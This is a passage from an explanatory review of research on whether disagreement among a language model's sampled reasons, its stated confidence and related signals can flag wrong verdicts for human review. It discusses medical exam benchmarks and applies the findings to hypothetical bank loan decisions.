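The keep rate is the share of the eight new answers that match the original one. In the pneumonia case, the model's queries were about infections that patients catch in the hospital. All eight new answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, so the keep rate was 0. The documents contained nothing unusual, but they drew attention to a fact already in the question.

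On MedQA, most of the new answers differed from the original in 14 of the 100 cases where the unanimous vote was wrong and in about 27 (4.2%) of the cases where it was right. Roughly a third of these overturned votes had been wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous votes, but the test missed the other 86 errors. The keep rate also counts cases where only a few of the new answers changed, which is how it reaches an AUROC of 0.642.

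Models sometimes give up a correct answer just because someone questions it, so Wang and colleagues ran three controls on the same 746 questions:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong votes overturned | Right votes overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge the answer | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

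The challenge alone overturned no votes, and counter-evidence had nearly the same effect without the challenge. This is good evidence that the documents' content caused the changes, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between wrong and right votes was 1.7 to 16.8 percentage points larger with counter-evidence than with unrelated documents (95% interval).

The test also worked with the other models, but they changed their answers at very different rates. On MedQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 changed 15.4% of its wrong votes and 3.7% of its right ones, while Llama 3.1 changed 54.2% and 28.3%. A cutoff chosen for one model would therefore be unsuitable for another. The test is also slow, with a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers.

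A bank could adapt this test by having the model search the applicant's file and the lending policy for facts that favor approval. The search might find a second salary that all eight runs had overlooked. It would not help if the salary were missing from the file.

A different model is another source of outside information. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. They also trained detectors on a model's internal activity, and adding a second model's activity improved detection of repeated errors in every test. Two models are not fully independent, though. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

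### What the reasons added to other signals

Rationale agreement was more useful combined with the counter-evidence test than alone. Adding it raised the test's AUROC on unanimous cases from 0.642 to 0.685 for MedQA and from 0.638 to 0.688 for the medical part of MMLU-Pro. The two measures therefore seem to catch partly different errors.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the reasons contribute across all questions, including those with split votes. They trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, on 34 features from the system's log and called its output the process score. The features exclude the counter-evidence test and fall into five families: agreement among the answers, spread of the answers, persistence of minority views, the reasons, and the documents retrieved. The researchers then removed one family at a time.

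On MedQA, the reasons were the only family whose removal lowered AUROC, from 0.696 to 0.682. Removing any other family left it between 0.697 and 0.703. Removing the reasons also caused the largest drop on the other two benchmarks, from 0.704 to 0.674 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.659 to 0.645 on MedMCQA.

Reasons were not necessarily the strongest signal. The other families largely measure the same thing, how difficult the question was for the model, so when one is missing the rest make up for it. The reasons added a little information that the others lacked. On MedQA, the entropy of the first eight answers, which needs no reasons or later rounds, had an AUROC of 0.681. The process score without reasons did no better, at 0.682. The full score's advantage of 0.015 over answer entropy on MedQA therefore depended on the reasons. On MMLU-Pro, the full score was level with answer entropy, at 0.704 and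 0.703.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A hospital that uses such a score has to decide how low the score can go before a case needs review. It could use past questions with known answers to pick a cutoff that keeps the observed error rate below its limit. But if it tries many cutoffs, one may pass by luck and do worse on new questions.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a method that allows for luck. The user chooses a limit on the error rate, α, and a small probability, δ, with which the method may fail. For each cutoff, the method starts from the assumption that the true error rate is above α, and approves the cutoff only if the data make that assumption implausible. ProbeGuard applies the method in this way:

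1. Set aside questions with known answers as calibration data.
2. For each cutoff, count the questions it would accept, n, and the errors among them, E.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing E or fewer errors among n questions if the true error rate were exactly α.
4. Approve the cutoff if this probability is below δ divided by the number of cutoffs tested. The division, called a Bonferroni correction, offsets the extra chances of a lucky pass.
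5. Among the approved cutoffs, use the one that accepts the most questions.

ProbeGuard sets δ at 5% and tests 20 cutoffs in each of two groups, unanimous questions and questions that reached agreement later, so each cutoff must pass at 0.05/40, or 0.00125. If a cutoff accepts 200 calibration questions and the error limit is 15%, it passes only with 15 errors or fewer, an observed error rate of at most 7.5%, which is half the limit.

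Wang and colleagues used half of the unanimous MedQA questions for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The score combined rationale agreement with the keep rate and did not use log-probability. With an error limit of 15%, the system could answer 55.3% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 50 splits.

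Meeting the 15% limit is a modest achievement, because only 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong and a system that gave all of them would have met it. ProbeGuard could not certify this because it had too few calibration questions to rule out a true error rate above 15%. With roughly 4,500 calibration questions, a hospital could have certified every unanimous answer without using a score.

The useful result is the fall in the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%. If those averages held across all 746 questions, the system would answer about 413, getting 37 wrong, and refer the other 333, of which it would have got 63 wrong. Four out of five referrals would be unnecessary, and more than a third of the errors would remain in the system's answers.

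A 10% limit is a better test because it is below the original error rate. No cutoff for Qwen3 met it with the initial calibration data. After Wang and colleagues added more unanimous questions of the same kind (n = 875) to the calibration set, the system could answer 21.9% of unanimous questions within that limit, with an observed error rate of 6.5%. The larger set also raised coverage under the 15% limit to 89.2%. The score had not changed, so that gain came entirely from the additional data.

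The guarantee requires that calibration cases and future cases be drawn independently from the same population. It can fail if the mix of patients changes, and it holds only on average, not for every type of case. Of the 11 medical specialties with enough questions, emergency medicine had the highest error rate among unanimous answers, at 26.2%. The error rate was 19.1% on the emergency questions that the system answered instead of abstaining, above the 15% limit. That figure comes from only 42 unanimous questions. Still, a bank could face the same problem if it calibrated on all loans and one kind of applicant had many more errors. The bank would also rarely know which past rejections were wrong.

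### What ProbeGuard has not tested

All of ProbeGuard's results come from multiple-choice exams. Wang and colleagues did not test free-text medical questions, and none of their benchmarks measures how often sound reasons for the same decision differ.

The three models are also small by current standards. Larger models make unanimous errors too, as the results for Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 show, but those studies did not compare reasons. A stronger model might explain its correct answers more consistently, which would make disagreement among reasons a better warning, but it might also argue more consistently for its mistakes, so that comparing reasons would catch fewer of them.

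ProbeGuard passes each referred question to a clinician with the documents it retrieved and a record of any disagreement. Wang and colleagues did not test whether clinicians find this material useful or whether it helps them correct the answer.

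## How do reasons compare with the confidence a model states?

Asking a model how confident it is takes only one run. If stated confidence were as good at predicting errors as disagreement among reasons is, a bank would have little need to sample and compare reasons. Few studies have compared the two directly. Most recent work compares stated confidence with agreement among verdicts, which is only indirect evidence about reasons, and the results conflict.

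Stated confidence can refer to either the verdict or the explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant for excessive debt and adds that it is 90% sure. The number might be the chance that rejection is right, or the chance that debt is a sound reason for it. These can differ because a rejection can be right even if the stated reason is wrong. The bank needs confidence in the verdict to decide whether to refer the file, and it also needs confidence in the explanation to write to the applicant.

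### Confidence in the explanation

In 2023, Tanneru and colleagues tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets. Three datasets contain arithmetic word problems, and two contain yes-or-no questions, one on general knowledge and the other on sport. The models either reasoned step by step or scored the importance of each word in the question, and then stated their confidence in that explanation. Their stated confidence averaged 94.46% and varied little, so people could hardly use it to tell which explanations to doubt.

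The researchers also measured how consistent the explanations were, either by rewording each question ten ways or by drawing five samples at a temperature of 1. For two step-by-step explanations with N₁ and N₂ steps, the agreement is

(M₁ + M₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

M₁ is the number of steps in the first explanation that match a step in the second, and M₂ is the number of steps in the second that match a step in the first. An entailment model identifies the matches. If two of the first explanation's three steps have a match, and both of the second's two steps do, the agreement is (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

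Tanneru and colleagues conclude that explanations of correct answers are more consistent than explanations of wrong ones, but their statistical tests support this only weakly. None of the ten differences for GPT-3.5 was significant at the 5% level, and only four of the ten for InstructGPT were, all on arithmetic problems. None of the eight tests on yes-or-no questions, the closest in form to a loan decision, showed a significant difference. The sampled explanations could also lead to different answers, so even the significant results may partly reflect disagreement among the answers.

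Newer models may do better at rating single statements. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 claims and contradicted five. Confidence averaged 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, but five contradicted claims are too few to show how reliable that gap is.

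Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, offer a statistical guarantee instead of a stated number. They treat an explanation as a set of words from the question. The model scores each word's importance from 0 to 1, and the method keeps every word that scores at least 1 − λ. To set λ, it uses n calibration questions in which people have marked the words they consider essential. The loss on a question is the share of marked words that the method leaves out. The method chooses the smallest λ for which the average loss on the calibration questions is at most

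α − (1 − α)/n

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α, if the question comes from the same population. In tests on medical questions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the losses stayed within the chosen limits. With an α of 0.45, for example, Gemini's average loss on one dataset was 0.44. Another version of the method keeps the guarantee when synonyms replace a limited number of words in the question.

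The guarantee holds however poor the importance scores are, because the method can always keep more words. But the two limits that Li and Huai tested, 0.45 and 0.8, allow an explanation to omit nearly half and four-fifths of the essential words, respectively. The guarantee also covers only which words matter. An explanation of a loan rejection could correctly include the word "debt" even if the model misread the amount and wrongly rejected the application.

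### Three studies of confidence in the verdict

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted errors much better than agreement among sampled answers. In October, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the opposite. Ding's July audit found that no signal was reliable on its own for hard questions. The studies used different measures, so the figures below are comparable only within a row. Higher figures are better in every row.

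| Model | Questions | Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 99 from TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.956 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.937 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5, up to 7B | 842, factual and mathematical | Resolution | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 from GPQA Diamond | Rank correlation | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Meyer and colleagues started with 100 questions and dropped one because its answer is disputed. Each model answered each question and stated its confidence, then answered three more times. Agreement was the share of those three answers that matched the original. DeepSeek made nine errors and Claude eight, so each error determines about a ninth of DeepSeek's AUROC or an eighth of Claude's, and the exact AUROC figures are very uncertain.

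Much of the gap comes from repeated errors. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra answers repeated the error. An error with full agreement can at best tie with the correct answers, so the AUROC of agreement could not have exceeded 7/9, or 0.78. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, so it must have been lower on most of those four errors than on most correct answers, and it therefore caught errors that agreement missed. Stated confidence was much less helpful on ProbeGuard's unanimous medical votes.

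Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on six sets of questions. This made 30 experimental cells of 500 questions each. They drew ten samples per question to measure agreement. Their main comparison covers only the 842 test questions, from ten cells, for which they had every signal. It uses resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different levels of confidence:

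Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²

Group k contains nₖ of the N answers and has accuracy aₖ, and the overall accuracy is a. A signal that gives every answer the same number has a resolution of 0. The models got 28% of these questions right, so a perfect signal would score 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Agreement reached just under a third of that maximum, and stated confidence reached about a sixth. Measuring agreement took about ten times the resources. Both scores may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the question sets, not only differences between answers to similar questions.

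Stated confidence had the smaller calibration error (0.033, compared with 0.068), which means its numbers were closer to the actual accuracy. But a well-calibrated score may not help to identify which verdicts are wrong. If 10% of a bank's verdicts were wrong, a model that gave every file a 10% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, and the bank would still not know which files to refer.

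Ding's comparison had wide intervals. For example, the correlation between agreement and being right could plausibly have been from 0.05 to 0.57. GPT-4.1 mini gave a usable confidence on only 39 of the 50 science questions and 3 of 50 contest mathematics problems. Ding also averaged ten ratings per question, so measuring stated confidence took substantial compute in this test.

### Why reasoning can inflate token probabilities

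A bank with access to token probabilities might use the probability of the verdict as a measure of confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show why this can mislead when a model reasons before giving its verdict. Once the rationale has concluded that the debt is too high, "reject" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the model read the debt correctly.

Let x be the case, r a rationale and a the verdict. Then

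P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

After a model writes a rationale r for case x, the probability that it gives verdict a is P(a | x, r). Each sampled run draws its own rationale, so the share of runs that reach the verdict estimates P(a | x). Suppose a model calls an applicant's debt excessive in 60% of runs and acceptable in 40%, and gives the matching verdict a probability of 99% each time. Any single run looks 99% certain, but only about 60% of runs reject the applicant.

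Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, drawing ten samples per question. They scored each signal of confidence by how well it ranked wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics problems with images, an 8B Qwen model that answered directly scored 0.43 for the probability of its answer and 0.35 for agreement among its samples. The version trained to reason was more accurate (80%, compared with 64%), but it scored only 0.01 for probability, while scoring 0.77 for agreement. Reasoning improved the agreement score on three of the four datasets. The exception was identifying breeds of cats and dogs, where reasoning lowered the score and did not improve accuracy.

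To test this explanation, the researchers hid every mention of the final answer in 3,900 rationales and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions of the answer had caused much of the problem. The study did not compare the reasons, but it supports sampling whole rationales, because one rationale cannot show what the model would have concluded from another.

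### What the stated number reflects

A model's stated confidence may also reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer and either gave it to an imaginary user or replied that it did not know. In four models running without a reasoning mode, including GPT-4o, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. It predicted the later choice better, by a median of 0.13. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, at 0.62 to 0.80, and in most tests predicted the later choice about equally well. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence. A bank that asks a model how sure it is may therefore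 learn mainly whether the model would issue the verdict.

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 TriviaQA questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, although five of them got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.527 and 0.683, and that modest success depended on the few answers given lower confidence.

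The models seem to have useful information that their stated confidence does not reflect. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a related study of Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli (2026) found an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence but 0.805 for a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The planned version used only questions the model usually got right, so it contained almost no examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. A version devised after that failure included all the questions and reached 0.774, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

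The study also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. This measure counts how many samples are correct, which requires the answer key, so the result does not show how well agreement would work on a new case.

### What explains the conflict?

The choice of dataset can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA alone, stated confidence reached an AUROC above 0.93 for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 but no more than 0.683 for Cacioli's small models. A stronger model seems to help, although the models were also asked for their confidence in different ways. Strength isn't enough, because stated confidence did poorly for the much larger models in Kumaran's tests, which used harder questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst failures where accuracy was low and the model's token probabilities were spread over many options. Stated confidence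 probably works best when a strong model answers questions it mostly gets right.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, 4% to 9% of the confidence scores crossed a cutoff of 0.8. The effect was larger in the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number, a verbal label, or a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The correlations between these three measures were only −0.07 to 0.25, and when the number was 90 or more, the model still chose to pass 27% of the time. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that larger models gave steadier confidence across different wordings. The request can change the answers as well. When Cacioli asked for one of ten confidence labels instead of a percentage, accuracy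 fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

The difference in the number of samples probably made agreement look worse in September than in October. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 70% of runs, three samples will all repeat it 34% of the time, but ten samples only 3%. More samples help little when the model repeats an error in almost every run. The number of samples can also vary from case to case. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling each question once a consensus had formed, which cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 without increasing the error rate of the majority answers.

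A bank can't tell from these studies which signal would work better on its loan files. It would have to test both on past cases, with the model and wording it plans to use. It should also check that the stated confidence varies, since it can't use that number to sort files if the model reports 95% on every one.

### Comparisons that use the reasoning

In the few comparisons that involve reasons, rationale disagreement has not clearly outperformed stated confidence. ProbeGuard's measure of rationale agreement did about as well as stated confidence on unanimous cases. Becker and Soatto's method beat stated confidence, but it did not measure disagreement.

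Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, compared the confidence models state with a score based on their reasoning text. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of exam questions. Their method divides each chain of reasoning into overlapping 30-word windows and uses embeddings to measure how close the next-to-last window is to each candidate answer. It skips the last window, which often just repeats the answer. The score is high when the reasoning is much closer to one candidate than to the others.

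When combined with vote counts from five runs, the reasoning score had a median AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. It did better in eight of the nine pairings of model and exam. The exception was Claude on MedQA, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 and the reasoning score had 0.66. In a separate comparison that kept the chosen answers fixed, the reasoning score also did better than the share of votes, by a median of 0.06.

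These results show that reasoning text contains information about errors that a count of verdicts misses. They don't show that conflicting reasons are a warning of unreliable decisions, because the method measures only whether the text converges on an answer. So two runs could reject the same applicant for contradictory reasons and both score highly.

### When combining signals helped

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also trained a statistical model to combine the reasoning score, stated confidence and coverage. Coverage measures whether a list of candidate answers written by another model includes the correct one. With four samples per question, the combination beat the vote share from eight samples in all six tests, by a median of 0.075. But calculating coverage appears to require the answer key, so a bank could not calculate it for a new applicant and could not count on the same gain.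 Stated confidence added information to the other two signals in only 6 of 18 settings.

Simply averaging the signals did less well. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement, AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Ding's average of several signals ranked answers no better than agreement alone (a correlation of 0.30 versus 0.31), but it reduced the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13.

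An equal average gives a weak signal as much influence as a strong one. Learned weights can avoid this, but a bank would need past cases with known outcomes to set them. A bank that already samples rationales could also ask the model to state its confidence each time, with little extra computation. None of these studies tested whether stated confidence and rationale disagreement together catch more errors than either alone.

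## When does the signal mislead?

Disagreement among a model's sampled reasons can send a correct decision to a reviewer. A wrong decision can also escape review because the reasons given for it agree.

### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested such checks on two human-resources applications, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes "career vision statements". Four models wrote texts for 80 invented employees. The same four models then judged the texts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text had a constructive tone, and briefly justifying each answer. Every model judged every text 90 times at temperature 0.

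The verdicts hardly varied. Average agreement across runs was above 99% for both applications. To compare the reasons, software extracted the core of each justification (a number, a quotation or a shortened assertion), grouped the extracts by their embeddings and calculated the share in the largest group. That share depended heavily on the kind of check:

| Check | Runs giving the most common reason |
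|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Vision statement is within its word limit | 30% |
| Vision statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | 47% |
| Review contains the required data fields | 72% |
| Vision statement has a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Review gives at least two project examples | 96% |
| Review uses a required phrase about growth | 99% |

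Shergadwala attributes much of this range to how much evidence a judge can choose from. A judge checking for one required phrase can quote only that phrase. An action-oriented statement may contain many suitable words, so a judge may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another to support the same verdict. If a text contains ten such words and each run cites one at random, two runs will cite the same word only 10% of the time, however clear the case is.

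Loan files can produce the same kind of false alarm. When an applicant has missed twenty payments, the model can cite any of them, so its reasons would vary more than for an applicant who has missed only one, even though the rejection is clearer. This can happen in any decision that several reasons would each justify on their own. The bank could avoid the problem by counting all missed payments as the same reason.

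Some of the disagreement probably comes from how it is measured. Shergadwala needed a cutoff strict enough to separate "155" from "156", which have very similar embeddings, and used the same cutoff for prose. Two justifications that praise a text's tone in different words could therefore count as different reasons. The same could have happened in the check for data fields if judges listed the fields in some runs and only confirmed in others that all were present.

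If two runs count 185 and 192 words in the same text, at least one has miscounted. The verdict may still be right, since both counts are under the limit of 200. But if the text really has 205 words, both runs have passed a text that should fail. Varying counts show that the judge can't count words reliably, so its verdict deserves little trust when a text is near the limit.

Similarly, a loan model might calculate an applicant's debt payments as 36% of income in one run and 39% in another. If the bank's limit is 40%, both figures lead to approval, but someone should check the calculation. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary software. The bank could calculate the ratio itself and add it to the file, which would remove both the disagreement and its cause.

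The study measured only stability, not whether the verdicts were right, so we can't tell from it what share of the unstable reasons would have been false alarms.

### Changed text is not always a changed reason

The choice of measure can exaggerate disagreement, as an August 2026 audit shows. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) ask whether anyone can reconstruct an automated decision after the company that runs the model has retired it. They reanalyzed data in which two Llama models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models each decided whether to approve or decline 50 cases, three times per case at temperature 0. This gives 100 model-case pairs per family.

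In the Llama family, the text of the reason changed in 40 pairs, but all three decisions were the same in 38 of them. In the GPT-OSS family, the text changed in 24 pairs, and all three decisions were the same in 22 of them. The decision changed in only two pairs in each family.

The comparison used exact text, so "The debt is too high" and "the debt is excessive" would count as different reasons. The 38 pairs are therefore an upper limit on how often the Llama models kept a unanimous decision but changed the reason for it in these runs, and the true number could be much lower.

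Unanimity can also be weak evidence that a decision is reliable. The smallest Llama model approved 49 of the 50 cases, so its runs would have agreed nearly every time even if its decisions did not depend on the files.

### Contested questions

Reasons often differ on questions that involve several legitimate concerns. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) collected judgments of 500 short moral scenarios from seven models and five people, with three of the people judging each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict about 88% to 89% of the time. The people agreed with one another about as often.

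For some scenarios, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list that included harm, dishonesty and broken promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of reasons they share by the number of distinct reasons across both. If one person picks harm and disrespect and another picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is 1/3.

| Kind of scenario | People with people | Leading models with one another | People with models |
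|---|---|---|---|
| Is this everyday action wrong? | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Does this excuse cancel a duty? | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In one scenario, someone refuses to pay a cash toll because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Those reasons are compatible, and there is little doubt about the verdict.

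People's reasons overlapped less than the leading models' did, but that doesn't make the people less reliable. Machidon and colleagues point out that one action can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once, so people who choose different reasons may all be right. They compared different judges, so their figures don't measure how much one model's reasons would vary across repeated runs. The scenarios' only answer key is the majority view. On questions like these, a high disagreement score may reflect the case's several moral aspects rather than a mistaken verdict.

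An exam question with one correct answer can have several sound explanations. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered MedQA questions on which debating agents' reasons matched least. Their software classified 23 as different but compatible reasoning and only two as contradictory premises. Most of the others involved explanations of very different lengths, or agents that had adopted the majority answer without giving reasons. Flagging low similarity would mark all 50 answers as doubtful, while flagging contradictions would mark far fewer. This fits the earlier finding that Claude's answers to competition mathematics problems were more often correct when there was more ambiguity about which solution was best.

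### When runs share a mistake

An error can escape detection if every run makes the same mistake and explains it the same way. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how often wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems share an underlying error. They aimed to improve training by discouraging errors that a model keeps repeating.

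One problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a fixed center touches a given curve. The two radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. All 32 solutions from Qwen3-8B found the values that lead to these radii, but many misread them. Nine solutions kept only the radius 9, and four kept only 41. Another six added one radius to its negative and answered 0. Solutions with the same wrong answer followed nearly identical steps.

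For a broader test, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem from six sets of competition problems. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared pairs of wrong solutions and judged whether both failed because of the same basic error. In 94% of 127 problems, solutions with the same wrong answer shared a basic error more often than solutions with different wrong answers. (The 94% is a share of problems, not the chance that two matching answers come from the same error.)

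This weakens rationale disagreement as a warning, since runs that make the same basic error will tend to give similar reasons. However, the test covered only problems with at least two different wrong answers, so it excluded every unanimous error. Gemini also saw the final answers when it read the solutions, and two identical answers may have made it more likely to find a shared error.

The result may also apply less to loan decisions than to mathematics. Few mistakes in a math problem lead to a specific wrong answer such as 41, but many can lead to a wrong loan rejection. One run might overlook a second salary, and another might count a repaid loan as current debt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different errors can produce the same answer even in mathematics. This should happen more often when there are only two possible verdicts, so comparing reasons should have a better chance of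 exposing the error.

But the measure has to detect such differences. Liu and colleagues used embeddings to compare the full reasoning in 403 pairs of solutions that reached different answers, and 308 pairs (76%) had a similarity above 0.95. Shergadwala used a cutoff of 0.95 with a different embedding model, which was strict enough to separate word counts that differed by one. A cutoff that splits short extracts too readily can therefore merge long chains of reasoning that contain different mistakes.

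### False reasoning that varies less

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that false reasoning sometimes varies less in meaning than correct reasoning. They asked about internet technical standards, which made the answers easy to verify. In these cases, the model kept returning to one false claim and trying to correct it, which lowered the semantic entropy. A referral system based on entropy would have treated these cases as safer than correct ones.

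Such cases seem to be exceptions. Across the whole test, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85, the highest of seven detection methods. Lu and colleagues also kept only examples on which repeated answers agreed closely, so their data probably contain consistent errors more often than a bank's would.

Hedging was another possible warning of false reasoning. When the model answered wrongly even though the question contained no false information, its reasoning had an average of 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 in correct reasoning. The false reasoning was only 37% longer, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. Runs that agree with one another may therefore still contain signs of doubt that a comparison between runs would miss.

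Newer models can repeat the same error on every run. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by a stated rule, ten times per request. On one request for 20 borderline genes, each model repeated its own selection all ten times. Gemini's selection matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's had an overlap of 0.14 with it, and Claude's shared no genes with it. Riasat compared selections, not reasons, but the task resembles a loan decision in that the input contains all the facts the model needs.

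Changing the wording revealed some instability that repetition had missed. Riasat wrote two versions of a request, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. Gemini's selections for the two versions had an overlap of 0.08, and ChatGPT's had 0.74. The versions were not quite equivalent, so some change was reasonable. Claude's selections were identical for both, although it had found no correct genes in three other tasks. A bank could reword its prompt as well as repeat it, but even together, these checks would miss some errors.

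### How the prompt changes the score

A prompt can make reasons agree more without making verdicts more accurate. Wang and Yang compared three medical agents that answered independently with three that saw one another's answers and then revised their own. They also tested a stricter format that required each agent to state a claim and the medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. When agents using this format saw one another's answers, they also had to say whether they agreed with specific claims.

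The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 72B on MedQA. Similarity is based on embeddings of the steps in agents' reasoning, and the last column is the share of matched steps that software flagged as contradictory.

| Procedure | Similarity of reasons | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 0.801 | 10.8% |
| Ordinary debate | 0.787 | 3.5% |
| Claim and ground, before debate | 0.835 | 11.7% |
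| Claim and ground, after debate | 0.912 | 9.8% |

Ordinary debate reduced contradictions but made the reasons slightly less similar, a combination that Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion. The effect was clearer on MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions with more answer options, where debate cut contradictions from 14.4% to 5.4% and similarity from 0.801 to 0.769. If the agents had settled their differences by adopting the same reasoning, similarity should have risen. Wang and Yang suggest that agents dropped disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones, and sometimes adopted another agent's answer without its reasons.

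Part of the fall in contradictions on MedThink-Bench, as on MedQA, came from excluding questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate, which were about 14% of the benchmark. If those questions counted as fully contradictory, the contradiction rate after debate would be 18.8%, above the 16.1% for independent answers.

The claim-and-ground format raised similarity even before the agents debated. The repeated labels "claim" and "ground" explain little of the increase. When Wang and Yang removed them, the format's advantage over ordinary debate shrank by only 6% to 10%.

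Debate in the new format did not improve accuracy over independent answers. With Qwen, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower on both sets of questions, and with Llama 3.3 70B it was 6.0 points lower on 100 MedThink-Bench questions. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the format may not have reduced accuracy. Wang and Yang don't claim that it makes answers more accurate.

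If a bank adopted such a format and kept its old cutoff, it would probably refer fewer applications. Even if referrals fell from 200 to 100 per 1,000 applications, the bank could not conclude that its verdicts had improved, because just as many might still be wrong. It would have to set a new cutoff using past cases with known outcomes. Greater agreement among the stated reasons would not show that they drove the verdicts, either.

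The structured prompt might still produce a more useful signal. Among the 50 correctly answered MedQA questions with the least similar reasons, it reduced the number with different but compatible reasoning from 23 to 0 and raised the number with contradictory premises from 2 to 12. Vague explanations may hide contradictions that specific claims make visible. If contradictions are more common when the answer is wrong, the structured prompt could cause fewer false alarms and catch more errors, but Wang and Yang did not test this.

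### Comparing different models

The main reply to the problem of repeated errors is to ask a model from another company, which may not share them. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score. They sample responses from the model they want to check, the target, and from several others of similar size. Let s_self be the average similarity among the target's own responses, and s_cross the average similarity between its responses and those of the other models. Then

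self-disagreement = 1 − s_self

cross-model gap = s_self − s_cross

total uncertainty = 1 − s_cross

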